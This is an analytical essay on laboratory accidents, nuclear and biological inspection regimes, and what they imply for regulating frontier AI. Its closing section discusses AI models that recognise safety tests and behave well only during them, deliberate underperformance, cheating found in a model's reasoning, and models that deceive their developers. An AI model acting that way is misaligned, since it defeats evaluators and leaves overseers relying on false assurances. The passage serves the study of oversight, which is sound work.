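In 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, and 49 quickly died. The same year, two researchers in Beijing caught SARS from badly inactivated samples and started a small outbreak that killed one researcher's mother.

American federal laboratories then had a run of similar lapses in 2014 and 2015:

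- In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that one of its laboratories had sent possibly live anthrax to colleagues who were working without adequate protection. Dozens of staff needed monitoring or antibiotics.
- In July 2014, it emerged that another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Staff had taken about six weeks to tell the agency's leaders.
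- The same month, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington.
- In December 2014, CDC scientists mixed up two sets of samples and sent live Ebola virus to a laboratory with weaker containment.
- In May 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax for 12 years, to almost 200 laboratories around the world.

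Nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly through luck and partly because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. If the almost 200 laboratories had received a contagious influenza virus instead, one infection might have been enough to start an outbreak.

The Defense Department's error lasted 12 years because one mistaken belief undermined the irradiation, the check for survivors and the recipients' care, which had seemed to be three separate safeguards. The laboratory irradiated the bacteria and then checked for survivors, but the check was too weak to find the few that remained. The recipients trusted the label and took fewer precautions.

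The reporting system was partly to blame for the failure to learn. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the federal programme for dangerous agents knew of ten failed inactivations between 2003 and 2015, and GAO auditors found 11 more (Klotz 2019, *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*). The total is unknown because the programme's reporting form had no question about whether a failed inactivation had caused the incident. Since 2017 federal rules have required laboratories to validate their methods for killing listed agents.

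### Human error and infections without a cause

Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity analyst, examined the causes of laboratory accidents in two sets of American reports. Laboratories reported 749 incidents to the federal programme between 2009 and 2015, and he attributed 79 per cent of them to human error. Among 128 incidents reported to NIH between 2004 and 2017, the share was 67 per cent. Most of the errors in the NIH reports were slips of the hand, such as needle pricks and spills. Klotz concludes that even the best-designed building will not prevent escapes.

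The exact percentages deserve limited weight. Klotz assigned whole categories of federal reports, such as spills, to human error, although a badly designed workbench can make spills more likely. He argues in his supplementary material (2019) that missing reports should not affect the percentage, because they lower the counts of all kinds of incident equally. This may be wrong, since people have more reason to hide their own mistakes than to hide a broken machine.

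The NIH reports include 11 cases in which a worker probably caught an infection that went undetected or unreported at first. These cases are the most important finding for tail risk. Human error explained three of them, but in the other eight, nobody knew how the infection had happened. In one case, blood tests suggested that three people had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, though none could remember an accident.

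The laboratory accidents that get reported are often the ones least likely to start a pandemic, because people can only report exposures they notice. A researcher who pricks a finger usually knows it, and can report it, take medicine and stay at home. Someone who inhales a virus without noticing won't take these precautions and may infect their family. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, was a medical photographer in Birmingham who worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory in 1978. Investigators have never established how the virus reached her.

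Routine blood tests of laboratory staff are the best remedy for unreported accidents, because they find infections whether or not anyone noticed an accident or wanted to report it. They would show whether a laboratory's containment is as good as its staff believe, although they are too slow to stop an outbreak.

### The latest American counts

The Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed agents, received 273 reports of "releases" in 2024. The term includes accidents that exposed a worker and escapes from the equipment that contains the agent. None of the releases made anyone ill. Laboratories also reported nine losses and no thefts. According to the program's summary, one laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses turned out to be record-keeping problems.

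The total is a poor measure of the danger from research, because 190 of the 273 reports came from places not registered to hold these agents. These places are mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and later discover that it contains one of the agents. The unregistered places accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. The 230 registered institutions, where 8,902 people have permission to handle the agents, filed the other 83 reports.

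The programme says that no laboratory worker has died from work with listed agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. That record does not include Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago who died of plague in 2009. He was working with a weakened strain that experts considered safe and the regulations exempted. An undiagnosed disorder had left too much iron in his body, which probably let the weakened bacteria thrive.

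Compared with aviation, the American system for laboratories has little beyond a duty to report. Laboratories must immediately report releases to the same programme that inspects them, can suspend their registration and can refer them for fines. The programme passes every loss to the FBI. It publishes yearly totals, but the details that would help another laboratory avoid the same accident often became public only after someone filed a legal request. Separate confidential hotlines have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. In a workforce of almost 9,000, it is more likely that staff do not know about the hotlines or do not trust them than that they have few concerns.

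### Why more reports can mean fewer accidents

Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* gives a figure of 193 reported releases in the United States in 2018. By 2024 the number had risen 41 per cent, to 273. Reports from registered institutions rose 26 per cent and those from other laboratories 50 per cent. As with French reactor operators, a higher count may simply mean more honest reporting.

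Suppose a laboratory has 20 exposures a year and its staff report 30 per cent of them. It then improves its training and stops punishing staff who report exposures. Exposures fall to 15, and staff report 80 per cent of them. Reports double from 6 to 12, although the laboratory is safer. Manheim and Lewis believe something like this happened in the United States. Reports of possible releases increased, but only about 1 per cent of them led to infections, and a growing share of those infections caused no symptoms and were detected only by blood tests.

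Canada is better placed to tell the two explanations apart. Since December 2015, every laboratory that needs a pathogen licence has had to report exposures and suspected infections to the national public health agency. Laboratories reported 46 exposure incidents in 2016, 89 in 2018 and 60 in 2019. Staff were probably still learning what to report, since laboratories are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in two years and then recovered. The agency analyses the causes, publishes the results without naming laboratories, and compares the number of incidents with the number of licences. It also enforces the law, so Canada meets aviation's standard for sharing findings but not for separating reporting from enforcement.

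Licences are a crude denominator, since one may cover a single room and another a whole university. A useful accident rate would need the number of hours people spend working with each pathogen, or the number of risky procedures, such as injecting an infected animal. Neither country publishes these figures. Diagnostic laboratories would need a different denominator, because they will have more accidents whenever more patients arrive with a dangerous disease. For most of the world, even the number of accidents is unknown.

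The missing information greatly changes estimates of the worst outcome. Klotz used federal data to estimate a 20 per cent chance that a bird flu virus modified to spread through the air would escape from at least one of ten laboratories in ten years. The NIH reports implied an escape rate five to ten times higher, which would raise the chance to between 67 and 89 per cent. He also estimated that each escape would have about a 15 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, so the chance of a pandemic over the decade is about 3 per cent with the federal data and 15 to 28 per cent with the NIH reports. These figures assume that laboratories handling such viruses have accidents as often as others do, which defenders of these laboratories dispute. Regulators could test that assumption by requiring the laboratories to record their working hours, test their staff's blood regularly and publish the results.

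## International inspection of nuclear and biological programmes

A national regulator can make laboratories report accidents, but it has no power over a secret weapons plant that its own government runs, so other countries have to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the other members use nuclear material peacefully. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for every member but has no inspectors.

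### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material are called safeguards. They are meant to detect weapons work, and a dangerously run reactor can pass them.

A government declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. The plants keep accounts of the material. If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 20 kg, it should hold 110 kg at the end. Inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and sample. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

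Inspectors plan their work around two numbers. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. The "conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
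| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

According to an agency text quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the time inspectors take to notice a theft should roughly match the conversion time, though they may take longer in a country where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity.

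The agency has traditionally aimed to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, so a state with metal in store could make the bomb parts between visits. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium may also be too high, since the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg is enough for a bomb. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, which few states would have done.

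Accounting works best for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, and works badly at plants that dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Inspectors could not detect the loss of 8 kg from the accounts alone, so they also depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence at the plant.

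### Iraq in 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They discovered that the government had been secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb for most of the previous decade. It had tried to enrich the uranium mainly with huge magnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. In June 1991 inspectors filmed trucks carrying parts of this equipment away from a site near Fallujah, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Some of the secret work had taken place at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, in buildings that inspectors had not entered during their visits before the war.

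Iraq had also planned to use the material it had declared to inspectors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its research reactors' fuel and make a bomb within months. The plan would have relied on the gap between inspections, but the Gulf War stopped it.

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct and paid little attention to whether they were complete. A lack of legal power was only part of the reason. According to the agency's glossary, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind Iraq had, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not. But inspectors had little information about where to look and no habit of demanding access to undeclared sites.

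### The Additional Protocol

The agency began a programme of reforms in 1993, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A government that accepts an Additional Protocol gives inspectors more to work with:

- It reports on activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges for enriching uranium.
- It lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours.
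- It lets them take swabs at those places, which can reveal microscopic particles left by enrichment or plutonium work.

In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites the next year, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the deception fourteen years before the test, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

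The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, about ten significant quantities (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them or said how much of the uranium survived. According to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, an interim peace accord in June 2026 was supposed to restore access. By November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain,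 France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never entered, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is increasingly concerned about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

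Refusing inspection is a warning sign, but an ambiguous one in Iran's case. A government building a bomb would hide its uranium, but so might one that only expected more air strikes. The strikes may also discourage other governments from declaring sites, because a declared site is easier to bomb. Diplomacy has not resolved the dispute, and the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026 (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

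### A biological treaty without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, members may keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty has a tiny support unit but no inspectorate. Members have promised to submit yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and past weapons work, but only about half do so, and nobody checks the declarations for accuracy.

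A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it almost immediately. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and had factories designed to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes,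 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but these soon stopped, and foreign inspectors never got into its main military laboratories.

### How the Soviet Union explained Sverdlovsk

The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in April 1979, described earlier, could have exposed the programme ten years before Pasechnik did. But Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and the security police took the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States and persuaded several scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, that it was plausible.

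Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue from the victims, which showed that they had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain why the human and animal cases lay along one line downwind of the site.

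Inspectors who could examine patients and interview families might have disproved within weeks the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Proving that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention would have been harder. Meselson and his colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped, and a laboratory may legally hold that much for vaccine research. To prove a violation, inspectors would have needed to enter the plant and see how much it could produce.

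### From the collapse of 2001 to the talks of 2026

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The US government argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biological defence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. But a programme as large as the Soviet Union's would have been much harder to hide if foreign inspectors could visit any of its sites.

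Members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because the remaining passages are the most contentious and delegations can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the report.

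Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether verification measures could be legally binding. Delegates also disagreed about how far countries may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). The final session opened on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

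Even if adopted in full, the draft would not create an inspectorate. It proposes another working group to discuss verification, a body to review scientific developments, and a scheme to help members use biology peacefully. It would also enlarge the support unit, though CBW Events (2026) reported earlier that delegates had left the number of new staff blank. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

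### What the two treaties have in common

The records of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention do not clearly show that inspection limits the spread of weapons. President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that only ten have acquired them, and that South Africa later gave its weapons up. However, Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and alliances with the United States gave countries such as Germany and Japan another reason not to build nuclear weapons. Biological weapons have not spread widely either, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit, although the convention has no inspectors.

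Large violations also went undetected under both treaties. The Soviet biological programme, which was not subject to inspection, was larger and lasted longer than Iraq's nuclear programme, which suggests that inspection helps. But Iraq hid its programme from inspectors who visited regularly, so inspectors are of limited use if they can visit only the sites a government declares.

Nuclear material is also easier to account for than biological material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium do not occur in nature in useful amounts, and making them takes reactors or enrichment plants, so a missing kilogram is hard to replace. With enough nutrients, a bacterial strain that doubles every half hour could grow from a milligram to a kilogram in ten hours (20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase). A thief could take a trace from a freezer without changing the inventory, so counting germs as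 the IAEA counts plutonium would be pointless. Vermeer finds more generally that successful governance has usually concentrated on physical assets, which are easier to monitor than knowledge.

Biological inspection can work if inspectors look for signs of large-scale production. UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of this, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, partly at a plant that it had claimed made animal feed. The admission took four years, even though the inspectors could go anywhere and Iraq was under severe economic sanctions. Few governments would accept such terms voluntarily. The method would also miss a small team growing a contagious virus, which could do far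 more harm than Iraq's anthrax.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members

Comparing only two treaties provides limited evidence, so researchers have compared countries inside and outside the NPT. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) found that members were less likely to have nuclear weapons programmes. The treaty may have restrained them, or the countries that joined may not have wanted nuclear weapons anyway.

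Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, and the treaty has no effect on anyone. Eighty of the 90 uninterested countries join it, but only two of the ten interested ones do. Two of the 82 members then have a weapons programme (2.4 per cent), compared with eight of the 18 non-members (44 per cent). Non-members are 18 times as likely to have a programme, even though the treaty did nothing. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued more generally that countries mostly comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

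The same problem affects the Additional Protocol. The European Union recently congratulated Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force. None of the three has a nuclear reactor, so inspectors will probably learn little from the new access.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to make international commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrains countries, but a government that is generally willing to sign treaties may still want a bomb because it fears a hostile neighbour. Almost every country has belonged to the NPT since the 1990s, so there are also few non-members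 to compare.

Selection bias can also make the NPT look less effective than it is. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and pursued nuclear weapons anyway, and membership made it easier to buy civilian nuclear technology. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the IAEA had helped them with technology for making or processing nuclear fuel. Some of these countries may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb.

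None of these studies isolates the effect of the inspectors. Members promise not to build weapons and also have to accept safeguards, so comparing members with non-members measures the combined effect of the promise and the safeguards. The IAEA's glossary calls the deterrent effect of safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable". Comparing countries before and after they adopted an Additional Protocol would be a more direct test, though again the countries that most want to hide something have the most reason to refuse.

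The number of countries with nuclear weapons is also only a proxy for the risk of nuclear war. Nine armed countries make 36 pairs that could fight each other, and 25 would make 300, so stopping the spread probably prevents many possible wars. But the worst war would be between the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, and the NPT does not require either to let the IAEA inspect its weapons. They used to inspect each other's missiles and bombers under a separate treaty, but the inspections stopped in 2020.

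## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Proposals for governing advanced AI draw on every field described so far. They include supervisors like those at large banks, licences like those for reactors, compulsory insurance like that under the Price-Anderson Act, and an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Most concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The proposals aim to prevent disasters such as large cyberattacks, biological attacks planned with a model's help, and AI systems escaping human control.

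### The transfer argument

Each proposal relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The feature lowered risk in its own field.
2. It did so through a known mechanism.
3. The mechanism works only under certain conditions.
4. AI meets those conditions.

If the first, second and fourth premises are each 80 per cent likely, and independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent. For rare disasters, the first premise is often less likely than that, as earlier sections showed. The fourth gets the least attention in practice, although researchers can already check much of it.

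| Feature | What it needs | Does AI meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Experts who do not depend on the industry | Poorly |
| Supervision | Few firms, and officials who understand them | Few firms, but scarce expertise |
| Prior approval | An agreed measure of danger, honest test results, and rules that keep up | Poorly |
| Liability and insurance | Harm that victims can trace to a firm able to pay | For moderate harms only |
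| Near-miss reporting | Small failures that warn of large ones, and firms willing to share them | Plenty of failures, but limited sharing |
| International inspection | Something to count, and governments that want limits | Countable chips, but no agreement |

### What the nuclear analogy can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic. Those on international institutions are more doubtful, and most that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits.

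Sceptics think the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is misleading. A nuclear bomb has one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Trained models are harder to control than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a thief can copy them like any other file. Governments built the first bombs, while private companies build frontier models. After Hiroshima, almost everyone agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

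Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the fields differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't support the transfer argument, because a useful concept is no evidence that a nuclear institution would make AI safer. The 43 works are also not a balanced sample of opinion, because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. An author who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would probably not appear.

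The sceptics' objections apply mostly to weapons. Private companies often run civilian power reactors for profit under a national regulator, which puts them much closer to the position of a frontier AI developer. Banks are closer still, since examiners mostly inspect records and decisions.

### Few firms, scarce experts

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Governments would require companies to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff at every level. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

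The main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Supervisors can learn about a technology while they watch it, and they can see models that the public cannot. A company may use a new model for its own research before selling it, so officials who looked only at releases could act too late.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition of having few firms, since perhaps half a dozen American companies work at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Teams of 20 for six AI developers would need only 120 people. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would also keep the number of regulated firms small.

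The list may miss an important developer, however. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey (2026) compares SB 1047, a failed Californian AI bill, with early industrial regulation. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3 per cent of that amount, and R1 outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

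Expertise is a harder condition to meet, as the history of steamboats shows. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress then required steamboats to pass inspection. Judges appointed the inspectors and could not choose anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many people who understood boilers. Some inspectors therefore had doubtful qualifications, and each decided for himself what was safe. An inspector had apparently approved the *Henry Clay*, which was carrying about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats when it was lost in 1852. Congress did not create a central inspection service with uniform qualifications until 1871.

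An AI regulator would have the same difficulty. Wills acknowledges that AI developers pay far more than governments and that supervisors may become too deferential to them, but he thinks some talented people will accept lower pay in exchange for public authority. Legal independence would not be enough if officials still relied on AI companies for technical knowledge, as Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission relied on nuclear companies before the Fukushima accident.

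AI supervisors would also have much less experience to draw on than bank examiners. An examiner who distrusts a fast-growing property lender knows of many similar lenders that failed, but nobody has seen a frontier developer cause a catastrophe. Companies could therefore more easily dismiss an AI supervisor's judgement as arbitrary. Supervision still has the best prospects of the six features, because it at least lets officials gain experience.

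### Agreeing on what is dangerous

Other proposals go beyond supervision to licensing. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that rules for the most capable models might include licensing. The campaign group ControlAI has since proposed that even applications built on a licensed model should need a licence, with automatic approval unless the application added significant capabilities. The regulator could also prohibit dangerous behaviour by models too small to fall under the main thresholds.

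Officials need a measure of danger to refuse a licence fairly. Reactor regulators have the calculated rate of core damage, which can be badly wrong, but regulators and owners agree on what it means. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, which all have established ways of managing risk. AI has no equivalent of the core-damage rate, because nobody can calculate the yearly chance that a particular model will cause a disaster.

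Researchers can measure some of what models can do. The non-profit evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

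Judgement is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The newest models were still "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could really be 4 hours or 23. At the current pace, a regulator using the measure could be about four months off in judging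 when a model crossed a threshold.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the error is much larger. He compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 would amount to a delay of only 18 months if AI were improving at real work at METR's rate, but Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, in which case the gap will keep growing.

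Even a perfect time horizon would measure ability, not danger. A model that can do a week of programming alone is useful to both a hospital and a criminal. How much harm it could do also depends on who has access to it, what it can reach, and how well its targets defend themselves.

A threshold set by Anthropic, a frontier developer, shows how hard such measures are to apply. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from an investigation by Cotra's colleagues at METR that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the investigation's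 central estimate was a doubling of speed, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.) That range extends well to both sides of the threshold, so the evidence cannot settle whether Anthropic has met it, and the decision rests with Anthropic, which also wrote the threshold.

### Rules that go out of date

The American government took more than fourteen months to replace its policy on dangerous pathogen research. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about fifteenfold in that time, and a hundredfold during a two-year rule-making.

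Fixed thresholds go out of date especially quickly. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would have fallen below $100 million in 2025, and the law would not have covered new models trained with the same amount of computing. Officials could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold.

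Outdated rules can also be too strict. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but the law applied equally to light motor cars. Parliament did not drop the flag and raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Critics have long blamed the law for the loss of Britain's early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

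Some opponents of early regulation say that governments should wait for firm evidence of harm. Other people warn that requiring proof first would delay rules until they were useless. GovAI took the second view in 2023, arguing that the probability of dangerous capabilities was unclear but high enough to justify targeted rules. The rarity of disasters supports this warning, because a regulator that must prove a rare danger before acting will usually act only after the disaster.

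But the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can disprove a rare danger either. The sensible response is to require more evidence for measures that are costly or hard to reverse. If the danger turns out to be small, making developers give information to a supervisor costs little, while stopping a company from training a model is much more expensive. Disclosure also produces the evidence that both sides lack.

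### Systems that behave differently when tested

An AI model, unlike a reactor vessel under inspection, might recognise a safety test and behave well only until the test is over.

Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well.

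Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. Its test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, and safe models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.1 per cent. Now suppose half of all dangerous models recognise tests and behave well during them. A pass then lowers the chance only to 5.8 per cent.

More tests of the same kind barely help, because the ability to recognise tests is a common-cause failure that defeats them all at once. Passing three would lower the chance to 5.3 per cent, compared with about 0.01 per cent if no model could recognise a test.

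METR looked for this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR concluded that this was unlikely, but the review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

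This is useful evidence about one model, now more than a year old. It depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reached its answers, and partly on statements from the company that made it. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models became more capable.

One reply to this worry is that people have always behaved better for inspectors. Banks can tidy their accounts before an examination, so regulators use surprise visits and continuous monitoring. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. This should catch a model that behaves badly whenever it is not being tested. It would be much less useful against a model that waited for a rare opportunity to do serious harm, because its first bad act could be catastrophic.

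Bank supervision, safety cases and liability all assume that somebody in the firm knows the truth, or could find it out, and needs a reason to reveal it or act on it. If a model deceives its developer too, even an honest company will pass on false assurances, and surprise visits cannot fix this. Developers and regulators would then share what Heyes, describing the owners and insurers of reactors, called "symmetric ignorance".

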